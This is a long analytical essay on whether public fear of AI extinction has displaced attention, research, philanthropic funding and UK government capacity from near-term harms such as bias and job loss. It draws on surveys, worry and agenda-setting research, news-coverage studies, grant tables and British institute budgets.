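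The three main measures also let participants give high ratings to everything, whereas a voter asked to rank issues or a donor with $100 has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, whether they supported policies on AI, and how important they thought other social issues were. These answers are closer to political action than ratings of AI's capability are, but the main text includes no results for them.

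It also gives no figures for how headlines about immediate risks affect fear of extinction. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that a finding in one direction need not hold in the other. Another reader thought the result might be true of people with only a passing interest in AI, but noted that some people deeply committed to one camp were dismissive of the other. Committed people are a tiny part of any national sample, but they write the open letters and advise politicians, so their attitudes may matter more than an average participant's.

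None of the main measures concerned institutional capacity, so the experiments cannot show whether reading about rogue AI makes people care less about understaffed regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted from present harm, but not as evidence about funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

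The experiments also date from the first half of 2024, when a headline about AI escaping human control described something speculative. By September 2026 Americans had heard about the Hugging Face incident and seen the heads of rival companies call for a slowdown. Real events might cause stronger fear than a made-up headline, and that fear might crowd out more concern about present harm.

### The finite pool of worry

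The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea of a "finite pool of worry" to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The idea is that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. After the 2008 recession, both Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh reported that economic troubles had displaced concern about climate change.

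The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harsher test, because a new danger disrupted people's lives within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became slightly more convinced that climate change was real. In June 2020, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid, and 33% thought the reverse.

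People had not changed their minds about climate change, but they tweeted about it far less once Covid spread. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 0.145% of tweets from identifiable places in the United Kingdom contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, the share was 0.064%. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found an even larger drop on Facebook, where Americans' sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% as Covid spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

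Stable answers do not quite prove that worry is unlimited. Mass climate protests, wildfires in Australia and a new law committing the country to net-zero emissions also came between the two British surveys. Without Covid, these events might have made people more worried, so the pandemic could have displaced some concern even though the answers stayed stable. Evensen and colleagues respond to this possibility by arguing that Covid was far closer to people's lives than the protests, and that people who had heard of these events were no more likely to have changed their view of how serious climate change was. That makes hidden displacement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

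*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. The researchers asked people how much they worried about various threats and how much attention they paid to them, and also tracked Twitter and the news. As worry about Covid and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

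Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) even argued in an early poster on this research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, that "worry begets worry", because people who became more anxious about Covid also became more anxious about climate change. But the effect of the pandemic's spread was tiny. In the supplementary tables of *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases went with a 0.01-point rise in worry about climate change and a 0.01-point fall in how much people thought about it. Worry about the economy rose by 0.06 points.

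The poster's more relevant result for AI is that when Covid took up more of the news, climate change and terrorism took up less, but the economy and unemployment took up more. The pandemic was closing businesses, so stories about it were often also about jobs. Whether fear of AI catastrophe takes attention from biased lending may therefore depend on whether people and editors see lending as part of the same story. Hoes and Gilardi found that participants' answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so people do distinguish them. But distinct topics don't always compete for attention, since coverage of Covid and unemployment rose together.

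Some researchers still defend the finite pool of worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) studied nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. When Covid cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it contained less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and accounted for news coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 presidential election. The link remained, though it was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

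The survey and tweet findings can both be right. Surveys record the views of everyone who takes part, including people who have not thought about climate change for weeks, while tweets come only from people who were already thinking about it and chose to post. If the most anxious people spent 2020 posting about the pandemic, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even though nobody had stopped worrying. This is only partly reassuring, because editors and politicians respond to what people bring up unprompted, so worries that people never mention may have little effect on policy.

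*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry mixed and mentions research in which concern about climate change fell during armed conflicts. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's worries over the previous decade. Most people have had much less time to form a view about algorithmic bias, so their concern about it might be easier to displace.

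### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that talk about extinction does not grip the public, though its critics often assume it does. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18).

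Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Their highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about a danger unconnected to their own experience. Psychological research supports these ideas, but the message test could not show which of them applied, if any. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, yet they did moderately well, which suggests that the strangeness of AI takeover may be more of an obstacle than the scale of the harm. The wording of a single message can also lower the average for a theme with only three messages. One line about an AI therapist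 that made someone doubt what was real greatly lowered the average for mental health.

The test is unusually useful for this debate because it forced people to choose, and they chose messages about jobs and children over messages about extinction. But the forced choice also prevents the test from measuring whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harm. A message could score well only by beating others, so the themes competed because of the test's design. Everyone also saw messages from many themes, so no comparison group had heard nothing about extinction. And the test measured which sentences people preferred, not whether they would sign a petition or phone their representatives. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw losing one to AI as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

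Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want more public pressure to reduce AI's risks, including the catastrophic ones. They advise talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. If people who fear extinction took this advice, they would themselves draw attention to present harm, although Gebru and other critics might distrust their reasons.

### Polls in 2026

Recent polls show many Americans worrying about several dangers from AI at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting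 workers. The pollster's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), lists these two priorities together at the top.

If 80% of people hold one view and 80% hold another, at least 60% must hold both, because only 20% lack each view. So at least around six in ten American adults wanted the government to treat both human control and jobs as high priorities. This is good evidence against the idea that a person must choose between the two concerns. It is weak evidence of how people would choose if they had to, because the poll let them call everything important. Most also rated protecting the environment and growing the economy as highly important.

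Fear of extinction appears to matter much less in polls that ask people to rank issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. Fear of extinction seems unlikely to displace other concerns if it has so little effect on people's priorities, though these voters answered before the alarms of September.

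Concern about ordinary harm grew over the same period. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* puts that figure at 56% in April 2025 and reports that the share who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

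A poll taken at one moment cannot rule out that fear of extinction has weakened concern about present harm. Suppose 80% of adults want the government to protect workers from AI, but 88% would have wanted it if nobody had ever warned of extinction. The warnings would have reduced support by eight percentage points, and the poll would still show a large majority in favour.

Two polls taken a year apart can't show whether fear of catastrophe weakens concern about present harm, because better AI models could raise both fears at once. Concern about jobs rose from 56% to 70%, but if warnings of catastrophe had been less prominent, it might have risen to 75%, or only to 65%.

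Comparing different pollsters is harder still. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, almost identical to the Associated Press figure of 64% in October. These similar figures don't establish that the company heads' warnings in September had no effect on the public, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the three answers in the October poll account for 99% of respondents. If many of Pew's unsure respondents would have chosen "too fast" when pressed, concern could have fallen over the summer without lowering the headline figure.

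## Have research, funding and public attention shifted?

News coverage and money are more limited than worry, so issues are more likely to compete for them. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) built a theory of agenda-setting, the process by which news coverage influences which problems people consider important, on this kind of scarcity. Zhu argued that agenda-setting is generally zero-sum, so one issue rises at the expense of others.

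### A contest between issues

Zhu argued that room for issues shrinks at each step from a campaign to a law. Interest groups can raise a great many causes, but an American television newscast of the time fitted 12 to 15 stories into about 22 minutes. When researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, people managed four or five on average at most. For two issues, A and B, the theory comes down to one equation:

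change in concern about A = b × (coverage of A × concern about B) − c × (coverage of B × concern about A)

The variables on the right-hand side are the previous week's values. The first term represents people who move from B to A because of coverage of A, and the second represents people who move from A to B. The constants b and c set the strength of each effect.

Suppose 10% of people name biased software as the country's biggest problem and 5% name AI catastrophe. Each subject gets 20 news stories a week, and b and c are both 0.005. Biased software gains 0.005 × 20 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points and loses 0.005 × 20 × 10 = 1 point. Its share falls by half a point despite equal coverage, because it started with more people who could switch to the other issue.

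Zhu tested the equation on the US budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 48 weeks of polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991. The deficit and the war drew public concern away from each other. But coverage of either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about their effects on the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, although two of those four were too weak to distinguish from chance.

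Applied to AI, the theory predicts that stories about extinction will draw attention away from bias and job loss unless reporters connect the subjects. A story about rogue agents that also explains who failed to monitor them could increase concern about institutional failure, much as war coverage increased concern about the recession.

The polls that Zhu used asked for the single most important problem, so the answers had to add up to 100% and some competition was built in. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that had the same design. It found that issues mostly competed, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed in six decades. Issues involving material values, such as prosperity and physical safety, were more likely to compete, while those involving "postmaterialist" values, such as rights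 and self-expression, were more likely to rise together. Extinction and job loss look material and privacy looks postmaterialist, so talk of extinction may be more likely to draw attention away from job loss than from privacy.

Competition can also occur within a single story. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, followed Twitter, blogs and online news for four months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014. They found that attention to the government's part in the disaster and attention to another target for blame displaced each other. Ball similarly complained that people discussed the Hugging Face incident as a story about a rogue machine when they should have asked about inattentive staff. Counting articles about AI would not reveal such a shift, because all of them would be about the same incident.

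### Searches and followers in 2023

The first attempt to check the distraction hypothesis against data appears to be a late 2023 analysis of web searches and funding, which Swoboda and colleagues later cited. Its author worked in AI governance, closer to the camp that fears extinction, and published it after noticing that people on both sides made confident claims without evidence.

The analysis covered Google searches for 14 topics: four subjects, including copyright and algorithmic bias, five critics such as Timnit Gebru, and five organisations. Searches for 11 of the 14 were higher after extinction became big news in spring 2023 than in the months before. But interest in AI as a whole was rising too, so a topic could gain searches and still end up with fewer than it would otherwise have had. To deal with this, the author made three assumptions:

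1. General interest in AI affects both searches about extinction and searches about present harm.
2. Searches about extinction also affect searches about present harm.
3. Whatever else affects one of these has no connection with whatever else affects the others.

If all three hold, one can compare times when general interest in AI was the same and see whether people searched less for present harm when they searched more for extinction. The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14 topics, positive for two and negative for two. All figures in the table are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary.

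| Search topic | Effect of one more standard deviation of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Actual change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Searches fell for two subjects and rose for a campaign group and a critic, Bender. People who read about Bender's quarrel with the pause letter may have looked her up without reading anything more about biased software. The same doubt applies to Twitter, where critics gained followers at least as fast during the surge as before it, and Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump. This is evidence that extinction talk brought its critics a larger audience, but weaker evidence that it drew attention to present harms.

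The third assumption is the weakest. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter, and a new model can prompt searches about both extinction and copyright. Lawsuits over training data or a critic's new book could also change search volumes for reasons unrelated to extinction. Most people who search for "copyright" probably aren't thinking about AI. The author admitted that the model was not accurate and rightly called its results weak evidence. The results make a large displacement of searches in 2023 unlikely, but a small one could easily have occurred.

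The author also asked whether climate change had distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. That share has fallen over the past three decades, so governments have evidently not forgotten air pollution. But the share might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

Later search data are no better. Allwork.Space (2025) reported that American searches about AI bias, ethics and misinformation rose steadily through 2025, but did not compare them with searches about extinction. Worldwide Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August, with no obvious event to explain either change.

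### What the news covers

Little of the news about AI's dangers has been about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries about AI's negative effects, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories.

| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
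| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

These shares put a rough limit on displacement. If every article about existential risk had replaced one about another AI harm, the other harms would have lost about one article in 14. The limit applies only to the number of articles, and a front-page story about extinction could draw more attention away from other harms than its share suggests. The shares are also imprecise, because the language model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories.

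*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a narrower study of six countries, also found that economic and environmental harms and malicious use were the risks covered most often. In the United States, 37% of articles covered economic and environmental harms, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered failures and limits of AI systems. The last category is hard to interpret because it includes both left-leaning outlets' stories about ChatGPT's weak guardrails and right-leaning outlets' stories about human extinction. The two studies used the same news database for the same months, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

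The totals also combine nearly 15 months before the pause letter with 19 months after it, so we cannot tell from them whether coverage of bias fell when coverage of extinction rose. Coverage of institutional failure is even harder to measure from these totals. People who hand-labelled a sample for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* created categories for risks of AI governance and of concentrated power, but the language model identified these risks too unreliably for the researchers to use the categories.

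AI takes up a growing share of the news. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon found that AI appeared in about 10% of stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, while climate change appeared in about 2%. When total AI coverage grows, stories about extinction and about lost jobs can both increase, and a subject unrelated to AI may lose coverage instead.

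Public attention shifted abruptly in September 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the backlash against AI had until then centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Then Jacob Coxon's resignation and warning drew 142 million views on X, and within two days senators as politically opposed as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were talking about the danger. This is the most likely example so far of catastrophic risk displacing other AI concerns in the news, because the subject changed within days and public attention could hardly have grown fast enough to cover both. But the view count does not show what people stopped reading. Sanders, for one, had already proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, so he did not have to drop one cause to take up the other.

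### Two literatures that rarely meet

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same camp. If two camps of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%.

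The separation is less complete than that figure suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, with keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were within their own camp. These percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if every tie is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, which suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp.

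Some of the other signs of division are weak too. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate in general. Within five co-authorship links, an ethics researcher could reach 16.9% of safety researchers but only 15.0% of other ethics researchers.

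Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. The remaining 163 fell into three groups:

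- 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without engaging with the other field's arguments;
- 59 worked on a problem as a matter for both fields;
- 32 attacked the other field's way of seeing things.

Fewer than one research paper in a hundred takes up the public quarrel. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side (1.5% against 0.3%). The scores are somewhat subjective. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

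The two fields nevertheless study many of the same problems, including systems whose decisions nobody can explain, malicious use, weak governance, and how to teach a model human values. Researchers in both fields also distrust current tests. One ethics paper objected that many benchmarks lack any definition of what they measure, while a safety paper found that a probe meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may merely detect the word "not". Among the papers that bridged the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety but only one of the 21 from ethics discussed institutional capacity, meaning the knowledge and legal authority that public oversight needs.

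The two groups of researchers can ignore each other while both grow, so this separation is not displacement. If no one moved between them, neither could take the other's staff. Displacement would require researchers who would have studied biased lending to study rogue agents instead. The mixed authors are the most likely to make that move, so the overlap that might help the fields learn from each other could also lead them to compete for researchers.

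The best sign of displacement would be a slowdown in ethics research as safety research grew. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so safety had plainly not crowded ethics out of the conferences by 2025. But six-year totals could hide a change over time. If ethics had produced 60% of the papers before 2023 and 40% afterwards, the totals could still be equal. Even then, ethics might have lost only its share, with as many papers as it would have had without the growth in safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found equal totals, but they assembled the safety papers partly from a list of 35 laboratories and individuals, and a longer list would have produced more, so their totals don't show whether displacement occurred.

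### What worries AI researchers

Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry about AI, which suggests that talk of it has not come to dominate the profession. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, who did most of the manual sorting of the answers, reported the results in October 2025.

| Worry | Share of answers |
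|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Regulation | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam contrasts the 3.4% with headlines about doom, but bias, the classic near-term harm, scored only a little higher. Worry about catastrophe also appears in other categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) total 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though some answers in these four categories were about less extreme dangers. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

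The question asked for people's greatest worry, so researchers had to choose, and most chose something other than extinction. The result shows how they ranked their worries before the events of 2026. It doesn't show whether years of warnings had reduced the share choosing bias from, say, 6% to 4.5%, because nobody had asked the same people the same question earlier. Researchers' worries also don't determine what they study. A scientist who worries most about misinformation may work on rogue agents because a grant pays for it.

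### Whose money is it?

Müller and Spielkamp claim that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation, receive "outsized resources". Their main figure is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research. That total comes from a 2023 LessWrong post, so it can't show whether funding changed after the risk of extinction from AI became a public issue.

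Funding for work on present harms was also growing. The 2023 analysis of searches listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. The table lists larger commitments on both sides.

| Date | Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
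| 2021 | Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $0.11m |
| August 2023 | Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $1.33m over 3 years | $0.44m |
| 2021 | Ford | DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $0.33m |
| August 2023 | Ford | DAIR | $1.10m over 2 years | $0.55m |
| 2021 | MacArthur | DAIR | $1.00m over 2 years | $0.50m |
| 2021 | MacArthur | AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.10m |
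| 2023 | MacArthur | AI for the People | $0.35m over 2 years | $0.18m |
| 2023 | MacArthur | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.50m over 2 years | $0.25m |
| Up to 2023 | Open Philanthropy | AI safety research | $336m in total | – |
| November 2023 | Ten foundations | Present harms | Over $200m | No timetable |
| October 2025 | Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | AI that serves people and communities | $500m over 5 years | $100m |

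Ford and MacArthur renewed three grants in 2023, each larger per year than the 2021 grant it followed, although Ford's 2021 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was smaller per year than the $0.20 million Ford gave in 2020. Ford made its two August 2023 grants after the spring's alarm about extinction, so the alarm evidently did not stop it from making them. MacArthur's 2023 grants may have come before the alarm, and the list shows no successor to its 2021 grant to DAIR. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so a change in priorities in May might not affect their grants until the following year. The large pledges are better evidence of a lasting commitment, but they can include money that the foundations would have spent on the same work anyway.

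Growth in funding for both causes does not show the displacement rate, which depends on what the donors would otherwise have done. Most of the money for the two causes comes from different people. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Ford and MacArthur, which both joined the 2023 pledge and Humanity AI, spend the income from old endowments, so Moskovitz's funding for research on rogue agents does not reduce their budgets.

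Suppose spending on catastrophic risk rises by $50 million. Donors who would never have funded work on biased software give $45 million, and a foundation gives $5 million that it would otherwise have spent on that work. The displacement rate is then 5/50 = 0.1. For the rate to reach 0.9, nearly all the new money would have to come from donors who would otherwise have funded work on present harms or institutions, and the main funders are not such donors.

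Some money could go to either field, however. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, helped to pay for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of both fields, and a funder with interests that broad has to choose between them. Companies also have to choose. OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for research on controlling superhuman AI, and might have offered them for something else. Müller and Spielkamp also describe a trade-off within AI safety, where money for research on extinction may leave less for nearer dangers such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. They give no budget that shows this, but displacement is more plausible here than with Ford's grants, because the same funders and researchers could work on either problem.

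Separate donors can also compete for the same people. If a foundation devoted to preventing extinction offers higher salaries, a researcher who has worked on both kinds of risk may leave a project on biased lending, and the loss will not appear in the project's budget. Even with a new grant from the Ford Foundation, the project could not quickly find someone with the same skills.

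## Have laws and government capacity shifted?

Governments are also short of skilled people and ministers' time. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner built a theory of policy on such limits in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). A government can work on many subjects at once by dividing them among departments, agencies and committees, so one regulator can study biased hiring software while another studies hacking. But creating an agency, changing a law or spending a large sum usually needs the attention of ministers or party leaders, who can handle only a few subjects at a time. A subject may therefore get little of their attention for years and then a great deal within months. US federal budgets fit this pattern, with many small annual changes and a few very large ones.

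A minister with room for one AI bill in a parliamentary session has to leave out the others, a choice that someone answering a poll doesn't face. If Jones and Baumgartner are right, routine work on near-term harm should continue even when alarm about catastrophe surges. Competition should be strongest over new laws, new money and senior officials' time.

### Britain's institute and its regulators

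British AI policy changed abruptly. Some people in the UK began to worry about catastrophic risk around 2012, according to the history *From Turing to Tomorrow*, but regulatory discussion then focused on bias and discrimination. By 2022 the government had decided to ask existing regulators to regulate AI lightly. After ChatGPT appeared, concern grew that this would not be enough. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and over 160 by the end of the year, and it planned to have more than 270 in 2024, according to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

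In April 2023, between the pause letter and the statement on extinction, UK ministers announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to continue its 2024–25 level of funding each year until 2030, if the need remained. Existing regulators did not get their own fund, worth £10 million, until February 2024.

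| Date | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2012 | All the work of the Equality and Human Rights Commission | £17.1m a year |
| 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute | £100m at first |
| 2023 | Fairness Innovation Challenge, grants for reducing bias in AI | Over £465,000 |
| February 2024 | AI skills and tools for existing regulators | £10m |
| 2026 | The institute's regular funding | £66m a year |
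| October 2026 | Extra money for the institute | £120m |
| October 2026 | Work on how AI will change jobs and industry | £10m a year |

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the regulators' £10 million "clearly insufficient". If the 19 regulators to which ministers later wrote about AI had shared it equally, each would have received about £530,000. The committee also pointed out that the communications regulator, Ofcom, was working out its response to AI while taking on broad new powers over online safety. It thought that policy should focus mainly on the present without ignoring existential risk.

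The money was also slow to arrive. In 2024 a minister said that officials were still designing a way to allocate it over that financial year and the next, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. An election in July 2024 then brought in a government with other priorities. The new ministers offered regulators £2.7 million for AI skills, but the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* presents this as a way to streamline regulation and get products to market faster. Kendall and Kyle's letter to the 19 regulators, in *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, asked each for a plan to support safe innovation and for yearly reports on its progress. The pursuit of economic growth explains this change of emphasis better than fear of extinction does.

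The ten-to-one ratio between the taskforce and the regulators' fund also exaggerates the imbalance, because regulators pay for some AI work from their ordinary budgets, though nobody knows how much. The government says that AI is part of the wider work of bodies such as Ofcom and the data protection regulator, which makes it hard to separate out the money and staff, according to Parallel Parliament. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had 20 to 25 people spending part of their time on AI in June 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Equalities Office* (2023). Their combined time could equal anywhere from two to twenty full-time jobs.

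### Did the institute take from other bodies?

The commission's budget is the best evidence against blaming the institute for weak regulators. It has been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which the commission's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told MPs and peers was equivalent to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly. The freeze had already lasted 11 years when the taskforce began, including the years when bias dominated British discussion of AI regulation. Restoring the budget's purchasing power would take about £26.3 million a year (17.1 ÷ 0.65). The extra £9.2 million is only about a seventh of the institute's present budget, but ministers who did not increase the commission's funding in those earlier years might not have done so in 2023 either.

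The institute's funding also came from a different budget. DSIT said it would pay for the institute out of public research and development spending, which was due to reach £20 billion the following year. Without the institute, the money would probably have gone to other research. If ministers would otherwise have given regulators £5 million of the £66 million that the institute now receives each year, the displacement rate would be 5/66, or about 0.08. The rate would reach 0.5 only if they would have given regulators £33 million a year, nearly twice the equality commission's whole budget.

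Staff are harder to account for than money. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has more than 100 technical staff, with experience at leading company, university and non-profit laboratories. Some might otherwise have stayed in industry, where they would not have helped a regulator, while others might have taken public jobs checking software for bias. In 2024 the government was considering more flexible pay to help regulators develop specialist skills, which suggests that some regulators already had trouble competing for such people.

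Senior officials' attention may have shifted more than money did. In June 2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Someone in both jobs can bring expertise about advanced models directly to the head of government, while the equality commission can send a report to a minister and wait for a response.

Other parts of government do use what the institute has built. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Commons science committee in a letter that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing (Kyle, 2025). He said the institute's scientists were already working with defence researchers and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. DSIT (2026) calls it an international reference point and reports that the institute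 has tested more than 30 advanced models.

Under these arrangements, the institute's work complements work on crime and hacking, which are near-term harms as well as possible routes to catastrophe. Kyle's letter mentions no similar arrangement with the equality commission. People studying job losses have also had trouble getting the institute's help. In July 2026 a Commons committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the date then proposed fell when MPs would be away.

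The institute may have given the inquiry low priority, or its managers may have been overstretched. A new prime minister had also taken office that July and merged DSIT into a larger department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such mergers take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly. A reorganisation can slow work on both catastrophic risk and ordinary harm. Even before the merger, DSIT had added "prioritisation", the risk that it would fail to meet its objectives on time, to its list of principal risks. In March 2026 the list had ten risks, and none of them was an AI catastrophe.

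### Bias leaves the remit

The institute's original plans covered both catastrophic and near-term risks. In November 2023 DSIT listed four subjects for early tests: dangerous uses such as weapons and cybercrime, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control. The effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and breaches of privacy. DSIT also said the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias.

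In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told the committee that it would no longer focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech" because DSIT was dealing with those through initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems are trustworthy). But DSIT had launched the challenge in 2023, the same year it gave the institute a remit that included bias, so the challenge did not replace the work the institute had dropped. The challenge provided just over £465,000 in grants (DSIT, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2025), about as much as the institute now receives every two and a half days.

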